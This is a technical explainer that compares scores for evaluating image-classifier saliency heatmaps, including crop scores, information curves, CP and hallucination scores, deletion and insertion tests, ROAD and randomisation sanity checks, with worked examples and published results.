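When two rate-distortion curves cross, they don't show which heatmap is better overall. Three scores published between 2017 and 2022 address this by combining the size of what remains of the image and the model's response to it into one number. Each formula therefore fixes how much more of the image an explanation may keep for a given gain in the model's confidence.

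### Cropping to the highlighted region

The oldest of the three builds on the smallest sufficient region, which is the smallest part of an image that is enough for a confident classification. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, illustrate it with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region shows only one seal, including part of its face and whiskers, yet the classifier is more than 90% confident. Their score approximates such a region with a rectangle:

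1. Select the pixels whose heatmap values exceed a threshold.
2. Draw the smallest upright rectangle that contains all of them, and crop the image to it.
3. Stretch the crop to the classifier's input size, even if this distorts its proportions.
4. Run the classifier on the crop and record *p*, the probability of the class that the heatmap explains.

The score is then

$$s(a, p) = \ln\big(\max(a,\, 0.05)\big) - \ln p$$

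where *a* is the crop's share of the image area. A lower score is better. A crop that covers 25% of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39 + 0.22 ≈ −1.16. One that covers 50% and gets 0.95 scores −0.69 + 0.05 ≈ −0.64. The tighter crop wins, although the classifier is less sure of it.

The floor of 0.05 keeps the score stable for very small areas. In a 224 × 224 image, 5% is a square about 50 pixels wide, and no score can fall below ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. The floor can change which of two crops wins. A crop of 2% with a probability of 0.6 scores −2.49, and a crop of 5% with a probability of 0.7 scores −2.64, so the larger crop wins. Without the floor, the smaller crop would score −3.40 and win.

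Dabkowski and Gal crop the image because other ways of removing pixels can introduce new evidence. Painting a region green, for example, may add evidence of grass and raise the classifier's probability for "giraffe". An irregular mask can also contain a faint adversarial pattern that changes the prediction. A rectangular crop leaves little room for such patterns.

The rectangle has its own drawbacks. It depends only on the outermost pixels above the threshold, so four bright pixels, one on each side of a dog, give the same crop as a heatmap that fills in the whole dog. One stray pixel in a corner can extend the crop across the image, much as it extends the hull in MST-C. If the evidence lies in two opposite corners, the crop includes everything between them. Scaling up the crop also enlarges the object, which may make the classifier more confident for reasons unrelated to the heatmap.

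*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation (2020)* objects that the metric scores a heatmap covering a whole dog lower than one covering only the face, because the face is enough for the classifier. That penalty is right if the explanation is meant to find a small sufficient region, but wrong if it is meant to find everything the model used. The paper instead uses the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside a box around the object. This score is calculated without running the model, and it would mark down an accurate heatmap for the watermark classifier.

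### A centred blob does well

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce masks in a single pass, and compared it with other methods on ImageNet photographs classified by GoogLeNet. Excitation backprop, in the table below, is another method that sends a signal backwards through the classifier.

| Source of the crop | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.366 |
| Central box covering half the image | 0.645 |
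| Gradient sensitivity | 0.451 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 |
| Trained masking network | 0.318 |
| Hand-drawn boxes around the object | 0.284 |

All the averages are positive because −ln *p* has no upper limit. A crop with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the score, while a small area can subtract at most 3.0. A few images that the classifier gets wrong can therefore outweigh many good crops, even if the heatmaps did not cause the errors.

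The central box is the same for every photograph, yet its improvement over using the whole image is more than two-thirds of the masking network's. Of its 0.721 gain, 0.693 (ln 2) comes automatically from halving the area. The remaining 0.028 comes from a slightly higher probability, so GoogLeNet did no worse on the central half than on the full image.

In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues included a soft blob in the centre of the image as a control. They used a different classifier and 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so their scores are not comparable with those above. The blob scored −0.97, better than Dabkowski and Gal's masking network at −0.85 and the default version of Gupta and colleagues' own method at −0.90. They suspect that the blob does well because the subjects of photographs tend to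 be in the middle. Random heatmaps scored −0.35, the same as multiplying each gradient by its input.

The central blob was an obvious way to cheat on file size, which ignores the model. It also does well on this score, which does use the model, because the middle of a photograph is usually enough for the classifier. The score correctly reflects that the blob is a small sufficient region, but the blob doesn't show which part of the middle mattered. Any average of this score therefore needs to be compared with the result for a central crop.

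### Accuracy against bytes

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, wanted to measure more than the smallest sufficient region. If a classifier recognises a husky mainly from the dog but also uses the snow behind it, an engineer would want to know about the snow too. Their performance information curves track the model's response as more and more of the image comes back:

1. Blur the whole image.
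2. Restore the true values of the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest. The result looks like a photograph with only the important parts in focus.
3. Save this image in the WebP format and divide its file size by that of the original. The ratio is the information level.
4. Run the model on the image and record its response.
5. Repeat with more pixels restored, and for every image in the test set.
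6. Group the results by information level, plot the model's response at each level, and measure the area under the curve.

The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of images that the model classifies correctly at each information level, which is the file size of the partly restored image divided by that of the original. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the probability of the original class on the restored image, divided by its probability on the original image. For example, if the original file is 150 KB and the restored one is 60 KB, the information level is 0.4. If the class probability is 0.45 on the restored image and 0.9 on the original, that image contributes 0.5 to the SIC at this level. A larger area under either curve is better.

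File size here refers to the compressed restored photograph, not to the heatmap as in a file-size score. Kapishnikov and colleagues give two reasons for counting bytes instead of pixels. First, counting pixels puts methods that highlight connected regions at a disadvantage. A grainy heatmap can spread the same number of pixels over a much larger part of the image, although people find cluttered pictures harder to take in. Second, some pixels convey more than others. A few pixels along the edges of a cat make a recognisable sketch, whereas the same number in a patch of fur reveal little.

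The second reason is about information and seems sound. The first is partly about legibility, so measuring size in bytes favors tidy regions in what looks like a test of faithfulness. Scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background create abrupt changes everywhere, which take many bytes to store. A solid region creates abrupt changes only along its border and wherever the original had detail.

Restoring more pixels doesn't always make the file larger. If blurring has changed the shade of an evenly coloured area, restoring half of its pixels in a scattered pattern creates speckle. Restoring the other half removes the speckle and may shrink the file. The image then moves backwards along the horizontal axis, even though more of the pixels in the heatmap's ranking have been restored.

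### Where the XRAI paper's rankings agree and disagree

The attribution method XRAI, which the paper also introduces, starts from integrated gradients. It divides the photograph into many overlapping segments and adds them one at a time, starting with the segments that have the most attribution per unit of area. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared it with seven other procedures and a random ordering on two networks:

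| Method | ResNet50 SIC | ResNet50 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
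| Gradient sensitivity | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |
| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.392 | 0.298 | 0.409 |

On ResNet50, Grad-CAM has a higher SIC than XRAI, and XRAI leads on AIC by only 0.001. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two are close together and well ahead of the rest than to say, as the paper does, that XRAI outperforms all the other methods.

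Both methods highlight connected regions, which compress into fewer bytes and so score better. Some of their lead over integrated gradients may therefore come from compression rather than from finding better evidence. Plotting the same heatmaps against the number of restored pixels as well would show how much.

In the lower rows, a random order surprisingly beats gradient-times-input by a wide margin on both curves for ResNet50, and is only slightly behind on Inception. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model, has a higher AIC on ResNet50 than gradient sensitivity (0.552 against 0.532) and than integrated gradients with a black baseline. Gradient sensitivity beats the edge detector on SIC for ResNet50 and on both curves for Inception. Edges take few bytes for what they convey, as in the sketch of the cat, so a procedure can do fairly well by drawing the outlines of whatever is in the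 picture.

Kapishnikov and colleagues consider their curves validated because the rankings match general opinion and their own look at example heatmaps. They also found a similar ranking when they tested how well the heatmaps matched hand-made outlines of the objects, and they suggest using the curves instead of this localisation test when no outlines are available. The agreement between the two is reassuring only if the model relies on the object itself.

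### Replacing bytes with visual similarity

The strongest challenge to counting bytes comes from *IDGI* (2023), which introduces a less noisy variant of integrated gradients. The paper reports that the partly restored images were unevenly distributed over the byte-based information levels, with so few at the low levels that the curves there had high variance. It replaces the byte ratio with MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look to a person at several scales. This change spread the images more evenly and gave smoother curves.

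Replacing bytes with MS-SSIM also changed which method scored highest. The paper tested ordinary integrated gradients and two versions that take a different path from the baseline to the image. Guided integrated gradients changes pixels with small gradients first, and blur integrated gradients moves from a blurred copy of the image to a sharp one. The blur version had the highest AIC on all 11 networks when the score used bytes. With MS-SSIM, the guided version was highest on all 11, and the blur version was last or tied for last on eight.

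A rerun of these tests in *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) makes the picture more confusing. It used rewritten code, MS-SSIM and 128 integration steps instead of 200. These are the AIC values for the network ResNet50V2:

| Test | Integrated gradients | Guided version | Blur version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, bytes | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| 2023, MS-SSIM | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.209 |
| 2024 rerun, MS-SSIM | 0.135 | 0.121 | 0.312 |

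The rerun reversed the order that the 2023 paper obtained with nominally the same measure. The blur version also came first and the guided version last on the three DenseNet networks, Inception V3 and MobileNetV2. Differences in code may matter as much as the choice between bytes and MS-SSIM. The rerun mostly supported the 2023 paper's main claim, that its variant improves all three methods, although the variant made no difference to the SIC of ordinary integrated gradients on ResNet152V2.

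Absolute values are even less comparable between studies. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has an AIC of 0.527 in the XRAI paper and 0.162 in the 2023 tests, although both used ResNet50V2 and measured information in bytes.

MS-SSIM also has a conceptual drawback, because it measures how closely the partly restored image resembles the original, so the horizontal axis no longer represents a quantity of information. Two images can take up the same number of bytes but differ greatly in their similarity to the original. A heatmap then gets a higher AIC if it restores the class while the picture still looks wrong to a person. This is a reasonable goal, but not the one Kapishnikov and colleagues described.

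Researchers still use both forms. In 2026, Myana and colleagues used AIC with MS-SSIM, alongside an insertion test and a deletion test. On ResNet101, ordinary integrated gradients had the highest AIC of the six methods (0.684) but came third on the insertion and deletion tests, well behind the variant from the 2023 paper. Like AOPC, all three tests depend only on the order of the pixels.

*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) adapts both curves to microscope slides of tissue, where the model classifies whole slides and labels exist only at that level. It restores informative patches and records when the prediction for the slide becomes correct. The evaluation focuses on slides with tumours.

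*DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that take both images and text, returns to WebP sizes. It plots them against perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer. It also rescales the information level so that the fully obscured image counts as 0 and the original as 1:

$$\text{information level} = \frac{B_{\text{part}} - B_{\text{hidden}}}{B_{\text{full}} - B_{\text{hidden}}}$$

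The three sizes, in bytes, are for the partly restored image, the fully obscured image and the original. Without this rescaling, a photograph whose file stays large after blurring would start partway along the axis. The obscured image in this test is a single flat colour, the average of the dataset. Scattered pixels stand out more sharply against a flat colour than against a blurred copy of the photograph, so a grainy heatmap probably increases the file size more here than in the original version.

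### Dividing probability by information

The third score is for explanations that take the form of a masked image rather than a ranking of pixels. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, call it the conciseness-preciseness (CP) score:

$$\text{CP} = \frac{\text{retained class probability}}{\text{retained image information}}$$

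The numerator of the score is the class probability on the masked image divided by the probability on the original. The denominator is the information in the masked image divided by the information in the original. Higher scores are better. An explanation that keeps 90% of the probability and 10% of the information scores 9.

Kolek and colleagues measure information in three ways:

- CP-Entropy uses the entropy of the image's coefficients. These may be pixels, wavelets or shearlets, which are elongated patterns that can point in any direction and therefore describe edges efficiently. The squared coefficients serve as shares, and *e* to the power of their entropy gives an effective number of coefficients.
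- CP-ℓ₁ uses the sum of the absolute values of the same coefficients.
- CP-ℓ₁ Pixel uses the sum of the absolute pixel values, whichever type of coefficient the method masks.

Suppose that an image has four coefficients whose squares have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The effective number is about 2.6, as it was for the four-pixel heatmap with these shares. A mask that keeps only the first coefficient reduces the number to 1 and so retains 1/2.6 ≈ 39% of the information. If the classifier keeps 90% of its class probability, CP-Entropy is 0.9/0.39 ≈ 2.3.

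Wavelets and shearlets need fewer large coefficients than pixels do, and dividing by the original image's information in the same representation is meant to offset this advantage. This is fairer than counting coefficients, but the units still differ between representations. Only CP-ℓ₁ Pixel uses a common unit, and it is also biased, because a bright region counts as more information than a dark one of the same size.

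The ratio also sets no minimum for the class probability an explanation must keep. An explanation that keeps 1% of the information and 10% of the class probability scores 10, which beats the 9 in the earlier example, even though the classifier has almost stopped recognising the object. In the two ℓ₁ versions, the score of a nearly black image can grow without limit, because classifiers give every class at least a tiny probability. This is unlikely to matter when all the candidates come from methods designed to preserve the class probability, but it would matter a great deal if somebody designed a method to maximise the score.

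### Counting invented edges

Kolek and colleagues developed the CP score to test ShearletX, a successor to CartoonX that masks shearlets instead of wavelets. ShearletX adds a penalty on the total brightness of the explanation, which removes the blurred areas that CartoonX leaves. WaveletX has the same penalty but masks wavelets.

Their second measure, the hallucination score, addresses masks that create shapes absent from the photograph. In one example, a pixel mask with no smoothness constraint produced the outline of a second, artificial barn. The classifier may recognise such a shape and keep the class probability high, even though the shape doesn't explain the original decision. The score is the number of edge pixels in the explanation that are not edge pixels in the photograph, divided by the number of edge pixels in the photograph. If a photograph has 2,000 edge pixels and an explanation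 adds 100 new ones, the score is 0.05.

The team proved that masking shearlets cannot create new edges in an idealised continuous image. At finer scales, shearlet coefficients shrink slowly at an edge and quickly everywhere else. A new edge would require some coefficients to shrink more slowly, and a mask can't cause this because it can only reduce them. Digital images only approximate the continuous case, so the team had to test by experiment whether the result holds in practice.

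The experiment compared ShearletX and WaveletX with a smooth pixel mask limited to 20% of the image and with the unconstrained pixel mask, using 500 random ImageNet photographs and the classifier ResNet18. ShearletX had a higher average than WaveletX and the smooth mask on all three versions of the CP score. Smooth masks created almost no new edges, ShearletX and WaveletX a few more, and unconstrained pixel masks by far the most. The team obtained consistent results with area limits of 5% and 10% and with another classifier. ShearletX took about 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for the smooth mask, 8 for WaveletX and 0.3 for integrated gradients.

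However, the unconstrained pixel mask scored best on CP-Entropy. Kolek and colleagues disqualified it because of its hallucination score. That was sensible, but it means the ranking also depended on a second score and a judgement about how many invented edges are too many. The plots mark 20% of the original edges, but the paper doesn't set this as a formal limit.

ShearletX also had an advantage in this comparison because its objective uses quantities close to those in the CP formulas. It optimises the class probability while penalising the number of shearlets it keeps and the sum of the absolute pixel values. The smooth mask had to use a fixed area whether or not the photograph needed it.

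The hallucination score doesn't run the classifier, so it can't separate harmless new edges from misleading ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that what looks like an artefact to a person may matter to the network, and propose testing for soundness instead. A method is sound if it can't produce convincing masks for labels that the model rejects. In their example, the model gave the label "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001 for a photograph of a bird. Suitable masks raised that probability to about 0.71, averaged over different numbers of kept pixels, even with a smoothness penalty.

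Soundness and compactness can conflict. In the paper's comparison on Imagenette, the version of its method with the best crop score, −1.18, had the lowest soundness of all the methods. That version skipped the usual step of building the mask at a coarse resolution and enlarging it.

### The exchange rate in each formula

For a single image, the crop score and the CP score trade off size and probability in the same way. Above its floor, the crop score equals −ln(*p*/*a*), so it depends only on the ratio of probability to area, and CP is also a probability divided by a size. Halving the size therefore makes up for halving the probability in both scores.

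The two scores can still rank methods differently over a collection of images, because one averages logarithms and the other averages ratios. Suppose one method achieves ratios of 1 and 9 on two images and another achieves 4 on both. The first method has the better average ratio, 5 against 4. But the second has the better average negative logarithm, −1.39 against −1.10, since lower is better. Averaging logarithms gives less weight to an occasional very high ratio and more to an occasional very low one.

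The area under a performance information curve does not trade size against model response at a fixed rate, because it adds up the response over all information levels. In the simplest case, the response is zero until an explanation reaches size *r* and then stays at *q*, which gives an area of *q*(1 − *r*). The last 10% of the information axis therefore counts as much as the first 10%.

The next table compares three explanations that keep different amounts of the same photograph. To make the formulas comparable, the example treats area and information as the same quantity and assumes a probability of 1 on the original image. The last column shows a variant of the crop score, 0.2 ln *a* − ln *p*, which gives size one-fifth of its usual weight.

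| Part kept | Probability | Crop score (lower is better) | CP (higher is better) | Area under simple curve (higher is better) | Crop score with less weight on size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | **−1.61** | **5.0** | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.80 | −1.16 | 3.2 | **0.60** | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.95 | −0.64 | 1.9 | 0.48 | **−0.09** |

Each explanation ranks first under at least one formula. The smallest ranks first by the crop score and CP, although the classifier gives it only a 50% probability. The middle one ranks first by the curve. The largest ranks first when size has less weight, so that halving the area makes up for only a 13% fall in probability.

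No theory determines the right weight. Dabkowski and Gal interpret their score as the concentration of information in the crop, which is a natural reason to give both logarithms equal weight. This puts the two quantities in the same unit, but it doesn't establish that halving the area matters as much as halving the confidence to the person who needs the explanation. A developer looking for a watermark may want the smallest region that has any effect, while a doctor checking a diagnosis may prefer a larger region that fully preserves the prediction.

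RDE at least makes the weight explicit, since the user has to choose it as the penalty λ. A researcher can do the same with any of these scores by reporting size and model response separately, or by checking whether the ranking stays the same under a few different weights.

Another option is to control for size before comparing methods, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does for language models. The paper argues that common tests may penalise some attribution methods unfairly because methods differ in how much information they remove from the input. It corrects its scores for the expected loss of information and plots them as curves. These curves distinguish methods that find a compact, sufficient set of words from those that find the evidence more broadly.

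## Testing a score before relying on it

A rerun of the accuracy information curve with new code reversed the order of the attribution methods, so a score needs testing before anyone uses it to rank heatmaps. The easiest tests are changing a setting that shouldn't matter and comparing results across many images. Randomising the network's weights takes more work, and building a network whose correct heatmap is known in advance takes the most.

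### Changing the replacement pixels

The obvious setting to change in a perturbation test is the value that replaces a removed pixel. *Back to the Baseline* varies this value in the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion works like pixel-flipping but adds up the model's remaining scores instead of the drops, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels, so a higher total is better.

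The experiment used the classifier ResNet50V2, more than 15 attribution methods and 11 replacements. Some replacements were single colours, such as black or the average colour of the dataset. Others were random noise, shuffled pixels from the same image, or copies of the image with scrambled frequencies. Over more than 2,000 photographs, the ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to the next under deletion but hardly changed under insertion. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on ResNet50V2.

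The problem appears even in a linear model. Suppose *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.9, so the original score is 2.1.

| Replacement | Scores when pixel 1 goes first | Total | Scores when pixel 2 goes first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9, then 0 | **0.9** | 1.2, then 0 | 1.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 1.9, then 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.7, then 1.5 | **3.2** |

A heatmap that ranks pixel 1 first wins with black, and one that ranks pixel 2 first wins with grey. Both results are true of the model, because pixel 1 matters more in comparison with black and pixel 2 matters more in comparison with grey. In general, replacing pixel *i* with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by

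$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight, and the best order for deletion sorts the pixels by this quantity. For a linear model, it is also exactly what integrated gradients computes when its own baseline is *r*. Integrated gradients is therefore unbeatable here if its baseline matches the test's replacement, and can lose if it doesn't.

*Back to the Baseline* derives the best methods for a linear model in two cases. When the test replaces pixels with black, they are integrated gradients, gradient-times-input, occlusion and RISE. When it adds random noise to each pixel instead, they are gradient sensitivity and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The second proof seems to contain a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and the lowest total comes from reversing the gradient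 order. Noise between −1 and 0 would give the published result. The main point still holds, because with either noise range the best order depends only on the weights and not on the pixel values.

### Why a stable ranking can still mislead

The team traced insertion's stability to unnatural images, which makes it less reassuring than it looks. They measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by comparing the network's internal representation of it with that of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. Insertion starts with nothing but filler, so it favours the heatmap that gets the image out of that state fastest. The ranking may be stable because it always reflects how the network handles strange images.

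None of the 11 replacements both removed the information and kept the images close to the training data. Some didn't remove the information. The network often predicted a class with confidence for an image consisting only of filler.

A generative model can fill the gaps realistically, but it may restore the evidence that was removed, as with the car next to the traffic light. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it and the generative model replaces that snow with new snow, a heatmap that correctly ranks the snow first scores badly.

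The proposed remedy is a filler image made separately for each network. An optimiser keeps the strength of each frequency at the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the patterns line up. It brings the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as it can, so the last layer's output depends almost entirely on its fixed bias terms. The images for nine networks looked very different from one another.

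This filler gave a better trade-off than the 11 standard replacements, but that doesn't show its ranking of heatmaps is correct, since nobody knows the correct ranking. The filler also makes networks harder to compare, because each network gets a different test. A simpler precaution is to report the ranking under several replacements. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but across 12 methods and 10 replacements, the ranking still depended on the replacement.

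Map-only scores need no filler, but they have other settings, such as the heatmap's resolution. Mesgari and colleagues resized VGG-16 heatmaps to sizes between 16 × 16 and 512 × 512 pixels. The order of the methods under MST-C barely changed, although the gap between the best and the worst narrowed at higher resolutions.

### The shape of the hole

Retraining is another way to deal with unnatural images. In ROAR (remove and retrain), a test Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains a new network on the damaged images. If the new network is still accurate, the heatmaps presumably missed the important pixels.

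But the shape of the hole can reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, an accurate heatmap covers the object, so the test cuts a hole on that side. The new network can learn the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the accurate heatmap gets a poor score.

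To find out how much this matters for real images, the team trained a network on the masks alone, which record only whether the test removed each pixel. This network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Their analysis uses mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If *C* is the class, *M* the mask and *x*′ the image after the test has filled the holes, then

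$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the class information that the new network can use. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. With a single fill colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so this term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask.

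Rong and colleagues therefore made the holes harder to see. They replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting each direct neighbour 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. When neighbouring pixels were also missing, they solved for all of them together. They then added a little noise so that the network couldn't learn to recognise the averages.

They tested the change on eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first and then the least important first. With a fixed colour, the two resulting rankings of the methods were unrelated (rank correlation −0.01). The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping retraining cut the time for one attribution method from 3,903 seconds to 33.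 They called this version ROAD (remove and debias), and Mesgari and colleagues later used it as the faithfulness test in their comparison with MST-C.

The eight methods were all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, a relative of deconvolution, so the result covers a narrow range of methods. Agreement between the two removal orders does not prove accuracy. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement might be undesirable, because one method could be especially good at finding *irrelevant* pixels. The fill relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this limits ROAD to images.

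The remedies for the two problems conflict. Averaging neighbours hides the hole but preserves some of the image. For example, it fills a gap in the sky with more sky. A filler image made for one network preserves nothing of the photograph, but it is the same every time, so a retrained network could learn to recognise it. Averaging suits a test with retraining, and the filler image suits a test without it.

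### Repeating the score on many images

A score should also give reasonably consistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes this idea from psychological testing, where a test must be reliable to be valid, though reliability alone doesn't make it valid. The paper ranks the attribution methods separately for each photograph and measures how well the rankings agree.

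The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one network with an accuracy of 86%. It compared gradient sensitivity, gradient-times-input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to LRP, with an edge detector as a control. The team scored the heatmaps in three ways:

- AOPC with the most important pixels removed first, where a large drop is good.
- AOPC with the least important pixels removed first, where a small drop is good.
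- The correlation between each pixel's value in the heatmap and the drop in the model's output when only that pixel changes.

Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels first, so the observed disagreement was 52% of that expected by chance. Part of this agreement came from the edge detector, which regularly ranked near the bottom. Without it, alpha fell to 0.37, and replacing the pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average reduced it to 0.13.

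A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the score is inaccurate. One attribution method might work better on frogs and another on ships, and an accurate score would then rank the methods differently from image to image. The averages over 10,000 images also had very narrow margins of error. So the result is stronger evidence against using AOPC to judge a single heatmap than against using its average to choose a method.

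The order in which pixels were removed was a more serious problem. Gradient-times-input and SHAP scored best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important went first, the best scores went to deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which beat most of the real attribution methods without using the model. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information that the network uses.

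Gradient-times-input and SHAP did worse than a random order when the pixels with the most negative values were removed first. The network's confidence in its answer was above 99% on 59% of the images, so removing negative evidence could raise the score only slightly. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or less, both methods beat the random order.

The team then compared the scores with one another, image by image. The correlation between the two versions of AOPC ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. A large drop is good in one version and bad in the other, so if the published figures use the raw drops, images on which SHAP scored well in one version tended to score badly in the other. This is probably because the classifier's confidence in the class of some images falls quickly whichever pixels are removed.

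Tomsett and colleagues present their findings as an example of what can go wrong with one network and one dataset, and recommend that others run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies two of their reliability tests to newer scores. The later work on mask leakage suggests that the fixed fill colour caused part of the conflict between removal orders, since a better fill removed much of that conflict.

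### Small disturbances and large ones

A score that agrees between images may still respond to the wrong things. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that nobody can check this directly without correct heatmaps. But one can check for behaviour that no good score should have. Their framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs the image or the network's weights, recomputes the heatmaps and tests the score for two kinds of failure.

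A score can fail in two ways. It lacks resilience to noise if it changes noticeably when a disturbance is so small that the network still predicts the same class. It fails to react to disruption if it doesn't change clearly when the disturbance is severe, such as replacing the network's weights with random ones.

Each test catches failures that the other misses. A score that gave every heatmap 5 out of 10 would be resilient to noise but would never react to disruption, while a random number generator would react to both.

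MetaQuantus disturbs only the image and the network because researchers can then check whether the predicted class has changed. They have no comparable way to tell whether a changed heatmap is better or worse. This choice makes the framework widely applicable, and its designers also propose using it to choose a score's settings.

A score could pass both tests without measuring faithfulness, and file size is a plausible example. A slight change to a photograph would usually change the heatmap and its file size only slightly, while random weights would often produce a heatmap of quite different complexity, and so a different file size. Mesgari and colleagues cite the MetaQuantus work as a reason for testing how much MST-C depends on its settings.

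### Randomising the network

Random weights can also be used to test the heatmaps, an idea introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a method describes what a network has learned, its heatmaps should change when random weights replace the learned ones. The original test measured how similar the heatmaps were before and after the replacement. This favours noisy attribution methods, because pure noise is unlike anything, including other noise.

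Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the comparison of pictures with a comparison of complexity:

1. Make a heatmap *e* for the trained network.
2. Sort its values into bins and calculate the entropy, ξ(*e*), from the share of pixels in each bin.
3. Give the whole network random weights, make a new heatmap *ê* for the same image and class, and calculate its entropy in the same way.
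4. Divide the rise in entropy by the original entropy.

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, *q* is 0.25. A higher value is better, because randomising a network removes what it has learned and should make its heatmaps look more like noise. Entropy alone is a map-only score, but *q* depends on the model because it compares heatmaps from two versions of the network. The formula would also work with file size in place of entropy.

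Comparing heatmaps before and after randomisation catches failures that a plain complexity score misses. A heatmap that puts the same bright disc in the centre of every photograph doesn't change, so its *q* is exactly zero. An edge detector also scores zero because its output doesn't change either.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset, with random heatmaps as a comparison. Even after they randomised every weight, none of the methods reached the entropy expected of a completely random heatmap, and no method was best throughout. They conclude that all ten underperform in absolute terms. That seems too strong, because it follows only if a faithful heatmap of a random network must itself look random. Randomising the weights leaves the network's structure unchanged. Grad-CAM heatmaps, for example, will still be smooth because software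 enlarges them from a coarse grid.

The score's maximum is also lower for heatmaps that are busy to begin with. With 100 bins, entropy cannot exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so a heatmap's entropy can rise by 130% if it starts at 2.0 but by less than 5% if it starts at 4.4, however much the heatmap changes. Entropy also ignores position, so *q* would be zero if randomisation moved a bright patch from the dog to the grass without changing its values.

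Above all, *q* can't show that a heatmap is right. Suppose an attribution method got every sign wrong, so that evidence for a class appeared as evidence against it. Reversing all the signs mirrors the histogram but leaves its entropy the same, so this method would get the same *q* as one that got the signs right.

Earlier critics had reached a similar view of the original test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task had distorted the test's results, and reports that plain and guided backpropagation both pass the test on redesigned tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) points out that the test ranks methods differently from faithfulness measures based on the model's output, and warns against using it as the main reason to keep or discard a method. Randomisation is best used to rule out methods that ignore the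 network.

### Networks with a known answer

The most direct check is to score heatmaps whose correctness is already known. In the linear model *f* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, with a black baseline, the correct values for the two pixels are 1.2 and 0.9. Suppose a wrong heatmap gives them 1.2 and 0. The entropy of the pixels' shares of the total is 0.68 nats for the correct heatmap and 0 for the wrong one, so a score that favors low entropy ranks the wrong one higher. A deletion test with a black replacement gives both heatmaps the same score, because pixel 1 ranks first in both.

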